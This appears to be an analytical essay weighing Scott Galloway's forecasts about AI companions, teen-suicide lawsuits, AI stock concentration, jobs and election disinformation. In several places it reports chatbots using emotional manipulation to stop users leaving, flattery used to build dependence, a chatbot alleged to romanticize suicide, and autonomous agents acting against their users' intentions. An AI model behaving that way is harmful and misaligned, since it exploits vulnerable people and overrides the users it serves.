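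Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also varied whether people discussed personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. In every group, the people who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more dependent on it and spent less time with others.

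That last result is the weakest part of the trial, though it sounds like *AiLONE*. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but let participants decide how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have talked more. Everyone also had a chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one.

A survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, has the same difficulty. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that people with fewer human ties were more likely to seek companionship there, and that those who did reported lower well-being, especially if they used the app intensively. This could be the start of Galloway's spiral, or it could just reflect who downloads the app.

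Galloway writes that more than half of teenagers regularly use AI companions. This matches a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents, ran in the spring of 2025. Its report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, found that 72% had tried a companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month, a threshold too low to show that they had a relationship with it. About a third of users found these conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends, but 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with companions. Chatbots therefore rarely replaced friends, though even a small share of American teenagers is a large number of children.

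Galloway also overstates how common companionship is among adults when he calls therapy and companionship the top use of generative AI. A popular ranking in *Harvard Business Review* put them first in 2025, but its author had compiled it from posts in online forums. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) classified a large sample of real conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT* and found that only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. That study doesn't cover companion apps such as Character.AI, where, by Galloway's figures, the average user spent more than 90 minutes a day, 18 minutes longer than the typical person spent on TikTok. The likely harm is concentrated among far fewer people than he implies, but they spend a lot of time on these apps each day.

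His case is strongest on the companies' incentives. He cites a Harvard study, also led by De Freitas, which found that some companion apps respond to a goodbye with emotional manipulation. One chatbot replied, "Please don't leave, I need you!" The team found such tactics in more than a third of the farewells they examined, and in experiments the tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. The two sets of results are compatible, because a companion can comfort a lonely person and also make it hard for them to log off. A company paid for attention has reason to build both features.

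### The lawsuits

No court has yet decided whether a chatbot caused a teenager's death. The case that came closest concerned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who killed himself after using Character.AI day and night. In May 2025 a federal court let his mother's claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead, but the parties settled before the court ruled on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*. AI Productivity, a technology site, says the company agreed to settle such cases in January 2026.

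The main litigation is now against OpenAI in San Francisco. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the city's Superior Court brought twelve cases together in February 2026, including the Raines'. By December there were 33, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). Much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter rules for defective products. The families reply that ChatGPT's design is defective because OpenAI chose emotional intimacy over safety.

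One of the newest cases is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. He started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later talked to it about Stoic philosophy. His father says in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that these conversations made his son believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer. The suit alleges that the chatbot romanticized death and did not end the conversation when Mathias spoke of suicide. These are allegations, and causation will be hard to prove, because suicide usually has several causes and Mathias, who could best explain them, is dead.

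Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the states' main charge as false claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also say that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent, much as they had argued against Meta, which settled in August. Galloway had drawn the same parallel with social media three years earlier. But the new complaints cover loss of control as well as harm to children. They cite autonomous AI agents that committed computer crimes against their users' intentions, and Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of such agents.

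### Age limits

Companies have moved partway toward Galloway's rule. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, and in January 2026 it began estimating which users are minors so it could restrict what they see.

Character.AI then filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, blaming high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The winning bidder offered $24.7 million for the business and its 21 million user accounts, or about $1.20 an account, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Galloway had called the opportunity in companions "immense", but holding people's attention for 90 minutes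 a day evidently did not bring in enough money to pay for the computing and the staff. The sale also leaves the new owner with many private conversations, some of them with children, and state attorneys general have asked the bankruptcy judge to deal with that first, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*.

In 2025 New York became the first state to require safeguards for AI companions. California followed with a law that makes operators remind minors to take breaks and lets injured users sue. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill to bar companion chatbots for anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The bill goes as far as Galloway wants, but it needs the governor's signature to become law.

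*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and opposes this kind. It argues that age checks and blanket bans failed for social media and would cut children off from useful tools, and it favors parental controls and narrower safeguards. *From bans to recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) would treat companions as a public health issue. Recalls would fit Galloway's older wish for a regulator like the road safety agency, and they would also protect adults.

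Five of the first ChatGPT lawsuits in San Francisco involved deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). An age limit would not have covered the three adults. Raine and Habib were minors, but both were using ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers as a general assistant, so a ban on apps sold as companions would not have applied. A ban on any chatbot that can hold a personal conversation would also prevent minors from using one for help with homework.

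## What does he fear from concentrated wealth and from misinformation?

Character.AI sold for less than $25 million at auction, but several of the companies behind Galloway's economic fears are worth trillions. He thinks the American economy depends so heavily on a few of them that a fall in their shares would hurt everyone. He also fears they will keep the gains from AI while the public bears the harm. The two fears are unlikely to come true together. If the companies earn enough to justify their share prices, wealth becomes more concentrated but there is no crash. The shares would fall if cheaper rivals undercut the companies, but customers would then benefit.

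### One big bet

Galloway (2025) wrote in *How Does the End Begin?* that the ten largest stocks in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 big American companies, made up 40% of its value in October 2025. He quoted the investor Ruchir Sharma's conclusion that "America is now one big bet on AI". If those ten stocks lost half their value and the others held theirs, the index would fall by 20% (0.40 × 0.50).

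Galloway estimated that such a fall would shrink the economy by 2–3%, compared with 4.3% in the Great Recession. By his figures, the richest 10% of Americans own 87% of the stocks and account for half of consumer spending. Since consumer spending is about two-thirds of the economy, these households would have to cut theirs by 6–9% to shrink the economy that much, which is a steep cut, though they can put off much of what they buy.

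He thought the economy would also suffer if the bet paid off. In his view, share prices reflected an expectation that AI would save or earn companies an extra $1 trillion within two years. If all of that came from cutting white-collar jobs paying an average of $100,000, 10 million people would lose their jobs, adding about six percentage points to the unemployment rate. But this calculation leaves out the extra revenue he had just mentioned, and companies that pay for AI out of new sales don't have to fire anyone.

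### Who keeps the gains?

Eight months earlier, in *A New AI World*, Galloway (2025) had described a happier outcome. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap chatbot almost as good as OpenAI's, and Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, had lost 17% of its value in a day. Galloway concluded that AI could be "enormously valuable, and at the same time a lousy business".

Galloway thought users might capture 99% of AI's value and manufacturers 1%. His model was air travel. His mother once crossed the Atlantic by steamship in seven days, at four times the price of a flight today, and he had just flown it in seven hours. Passengers have gained enormously from jets, but airlines have repeatedly lost in bad years what they earned in good ones. He had seen the same thing in personal computers as a director of Gateway. The company was, by his account, the second-largest manufacturer, and it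 sold itself partly because its chief executive feared running out of money.

Galloway gave three signs that a technology will enrich the public more than shareholders: government or universities paid for the early work, the designs are open, or the technology is too basic to monopolize. These signs don't predict much, since he listed GPS among the technologies that produced trillion-dollar companies and, a few paragraphs later, among the government-backed ones with widely shared benefits.

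Cheap AI also helps its customers first, and many of them are companies. If a bank halves the cost of its paperwork, its clients gain only if competition from other banks forces it to lower its fees. According to a Goldman Sachs note reported by Fortune (2026), the industries most exposed to AI, which are information, finance and professional services, are already the most concentrated and profitable in the economy. Much of the saving could therefore become profit, most of which would go to the households that own 87% of the stocks. So price competition among AI companies could ruin their shareholders and still leave wealth more concentrated.

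### Did AI stocks fall in 2026?

In December 2025, Galloway forecast in *2026 Predictions* (2025) that AI stocks would correct, meaning fall at least 10% from a peak. He expected China to cause the correction by flooding the market with cheap models, and thought a recession would probably follow. A month earlier, he had considered the implosion of OpenAI the most likely trigger, according to Fortune (2025). By May 2026 he was predicting a correction of 40–50%, according to Shortform's *Scott Galloway* (2026), a summary of his interview with The Diary Of A CEO. That fits his earlier calculation if he meant the AI companies' shares. For the whole index to fall that far, the AI companies would have to become worthless or other companies' shares would have to fall too.

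The correction came in the autumn. The technology-heavy Nasdaq had entered one by November 5, as investors expected the newly elected Congress to regulate AI more strictly (Fitzgerald, *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory*, 2026). On November 20 the S&P 500 fell 3.7% to 6,910, more than 10% below its record of October 6 (NPR, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026). Most stocks outside technology rose that day, which supports Galloway's assumption that the rest of the market would hold, though only for that day. The S&P 500 had recovered to about 7,300 by December 4 (24/7 Wall St., *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat*, 2026).

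He deserves some credit for this forecast, but corrections are common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'*, quotes a count of 15 since 1983, so a prediction of one in any given year has roughly a one-in-three chance of being right. Even at its November low, the S&P 500 was slightly higher than at the end of 2025, so an investor who sold the index on Galloway's advice and stayed out gained nothing.

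He was less accurate about the cause. Reports at the time attributed the fall to borrowing costs, slower building of data centers, the midterm elections and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Chinese competition may have been a background factor. The economist Paul Krugman thinks investors had priced AI companies as future monopolies, although cheap Chinese models offer most of the same performance. Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, also points out that AI-related companies were almost half of the S&P 500 before the fall. Halving their value would therefore take nearly 25% off the index. The recession had not arrived by early December, but recessions usually take more than two weeks to show up in the data.

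### The job apocalypse

In *Apocalypse No*, which Prof G Media published on May 8, 2026, Galloway called the job apocalypse "a marketing strategy" that AI companies use to attract capital. A day earlier, the venture capital firm a16z had dismissed the same fear as "unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*). As an investor in AI, a16z has an obvious interest in calming the public, so its reassurance is as open to suspicion as the AI companies' warnings.

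Galloway's employment figures are a better argument. According to his essay on Prof G Media, the number of American technology workers rose by about 900,000 between 2020 and 2023, to 9.6 million, and has barely changed since. Meta's plan to cut 10% of its staff would only return it to its size in 2021. After its cuts, Microsoft would still employ 47% more people than in the year before the pandemic. He thinks companies that hired too many people, or that need cash for chips, now describe ordinary layoffs as progress in AI.

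In one of the three scenarios he considers, the AI bubble bursts and causes a recession. Employers tend to automate in recessions, when they are cutting staff anyway, and some of those jobs never return. Travel agents lost their jobs in the dot-com bust, years after online booking began. In another scenario, AI spreads slowly enough for people to adapt, and cheaper work creates more demand for it. Relative to population, the number of accountants quadrupled in the 40 years after the first electronic spreadsheet.

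In the most frightening scenario, AI eliminates jobs in every industry faster than new ones appear. Galloway replies that unrest usually comes from people who work and still go hungry. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the scenario is unlikely.

Some readers made that objection beneath the essay on Prof G Media. One argued that Galloway was treating the flaws of current AI as permanent, even though people had been predicting a stall since GPT-3 and progress had only accelerated. Another pointed out that earlier machines replaced muscle and calculation, while companies are building AI to exercise judgment. If they are right, the history of accountants is a poor guide, because spreadsheets automated only part of an accountant's job. Galloway's figures cover what had happened by May 2026, so they can't rule out faster change later.

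Mass unemployment had still not arrived by November, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

| United States | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with jobs | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| Unemployed people | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Share of people over 15 working or looking for work | 62.5% | 61.8% |
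| Unemployment among college graduates aged 25 and over | 2.9% | 2.4% |

Unemployment fell although slightly fewer people had jobs, because about a million people left the labor force. If the share of people working or looking for work had stayed at 62.5%, unemployment would have been about 5.1% with the same number of jobs. Retirement and lower immigration could explain much of the decline in that share, and only 328,000 people had given up looking because they thought there were no jobs. Pay also rose more slowly than prices, with hourly pay up 3% over the year and prices up 3.7%, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

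### The missing junior jobs

National job totals can hide losses among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records for millions of American workers through June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in other occupations. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

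The 19% is a relative gap between two groups of occupations, not the share of these jobs that AI has taken. After November 2022, employment of this age group fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the less exposed ones, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026). Dividing one result by the other gives the gap (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81), so about half of it reflects growth in the less exposed occupations. The gap also shrinks when the researchers account for education, and part of it predates the spread of generative AI, according to a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu (冷眸, 2026, *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*). One of the three researchers described their findings as "Correlations, not causal" in slides for California legislators (Chandar, 2026, *AI and Labor Market Trends*).

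In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for a jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 and found none, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. The two studies can both be right. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café is missing from the exposed occupation's payrolls but isn't unemployed. Remote work may also explain some of the difference. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research in which the apparent effect of AI becomes much weaker after accounting for which jobs people can do from home.

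There are early signs of the growth Galloway expects. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites a finding that industries more exposed to AI had about 20% more new start-ups. But through early 2026, new workplaces in these industries had created no more jobs than those in comparable industries, and existing workplaces had lost no more jobs.

In October 2025 Galloway cited an earlier version of the Stanford study, which put the decline among young workers at 13%, and suggested that recent graduates might be the canary in the coal mine. In May he gave that role to technology workers of all ages and left the study out, although the gap had widened. He had earlier named 10 million lost jobs as one of two likely outcomes, but now said he didn't believe in the job apocalypse. He may have decided that the AI companies would fail to deliver their trillion, which would fit his prediction of a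 crash. He is right so far that AI has not caused mass unemployment, but he too easily dismisses the evidence that it is harming people at the start of their careers.

### The disinformation apocalypse that didn't come

Galloway's most specific prediction about misinformation was wrong. In his June 2023 essay *Techno-Narcissism*, he wrote that the first huge harm from AI would be a "disinformation apocalypse" before the 2024 presidential election and elections in other NATO countries. He expected Fancy Bear, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, to smear President Biden's supporters and release many fake videos of Biden falling down and mumbling.

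People did try to use AI to influence the 2024 election. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an AI copy of Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The political consultant behind it was a Democrat, and Biden won the primary easily. Russian operatives used AI too, but one of their best-known fakes, a video of a man tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania, was staged with an actor and didn't need AI. The most damaging video of Biden was real footage of a live debate in June, where about 51 million people watched him struggle. He left the race within a month.

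Reviews after the election found little sign of an apocalypse. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found that half the cases they examined from elections around the world involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around the year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and fact-checkers miss things, but the true share would have to be many times higher for the forecast to hold.

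The evidence from other NATO countries is slightly stronger. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording decided the result. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after reports of a covert campaign on TikTok. The campaign was a serious attack on the election, but it seems to have relied mainly on coordinated accounts and paid influencers rather than AI.

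Crude lies were already plentiful and easy to make before AI, and their makers struggled mainly to get people to notice and believe them. Galloway and many others assumed instead that fakes were scarce because they were hard to make. AI may help more with getting people to believe a lie, because it can converse with them. In *Persuading voters using human-AI dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans discuss the 2024 election with a chatbot that favored one candidate. The chatbot favoring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

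These experiments are a good reason to keep worrying, but they don't show that the forecast was right. The participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot about politics, while a campaign would first have to get its opponents' supporters to do so. According to Shortform, Galloway said in May 2026 that Iran was winning the information war against the United States with AI-generated propaganda, but propaganda can be popular without changing many minds.

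The 2026 midterms were a harder test than 2024, because campaigns had much better models. AI was an issue in those races, and NPR reported that candidates who wanted to slow the building of data centers won state and federal seats. Those wins are evidence of what voters thought about AI, but they don't show whether AI deceived voters. To find out, researchers would need to count the fakes, learn who saw them and compare them with ordinary lies, as they did after 2024. Galloway was wrong about 2024, though he was right that people would try to deceive voters with AI. He may still prove right about later elections.

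### More competition and more arrests

Galloway's economic remedies are competition, better business models and the prosecution of executives. Breaking up the largest companies, which he has discussed, could spread the gains from AI more widely, but it would do little to make the market less fragile. If regulators split a giant into three AI companies, its shareholders would own all three, and bad news about AI would hurt all three at once. Tougher competition would also cut the profits that support share prices. Someone worried about a crash would therefore want help ready for people who lose their jobs in it, and in 2023 Galloway asked for safety nets for workers displaced by AI.

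He didn't say what a better business model would be. His complaint about social media suggests one that doesn't earn more by holding people's attention, such as a flat subscription. But many people already pay a monthly fee for a chatbot, and a company that wants to avoid cancellations still has a reason to make its chatbot hard to leave.

According to Shortform, Galloway said in the May interview that technology executives mostly do what capitalism rewards, and that voters and officials are to blame for failing to restrain them. If so, legislators must outlaw the conduct he objects to before anyone can be prosecuted for it. He also said that about 300 billionaires supply 20% of political donations, which would help to explain why legislators haven't acted. Even a clear case can fail in court. Federal regulators fined the consultant behind the fake Biden call $6 million, but a New Hampshire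 jury acquitted him of every criminal charge.

A concentrated market also makes it risky to punish a famous executive. In *There Is No (Business) God*, Galloway (2026) argued after Huang's resignation that founders are replaceable, and noted that Apple's shares have risen 23-fold since Steve Jobs handed over to Tim Cook. But Nvidia lost more than a quarter of its value in the weeks after the Huang scandal broke, and millions of Americans hold Nvidia in their retirement accounts. A prosecutor who pursued the head of such a company would risk causing the market fall that Galloway fears.
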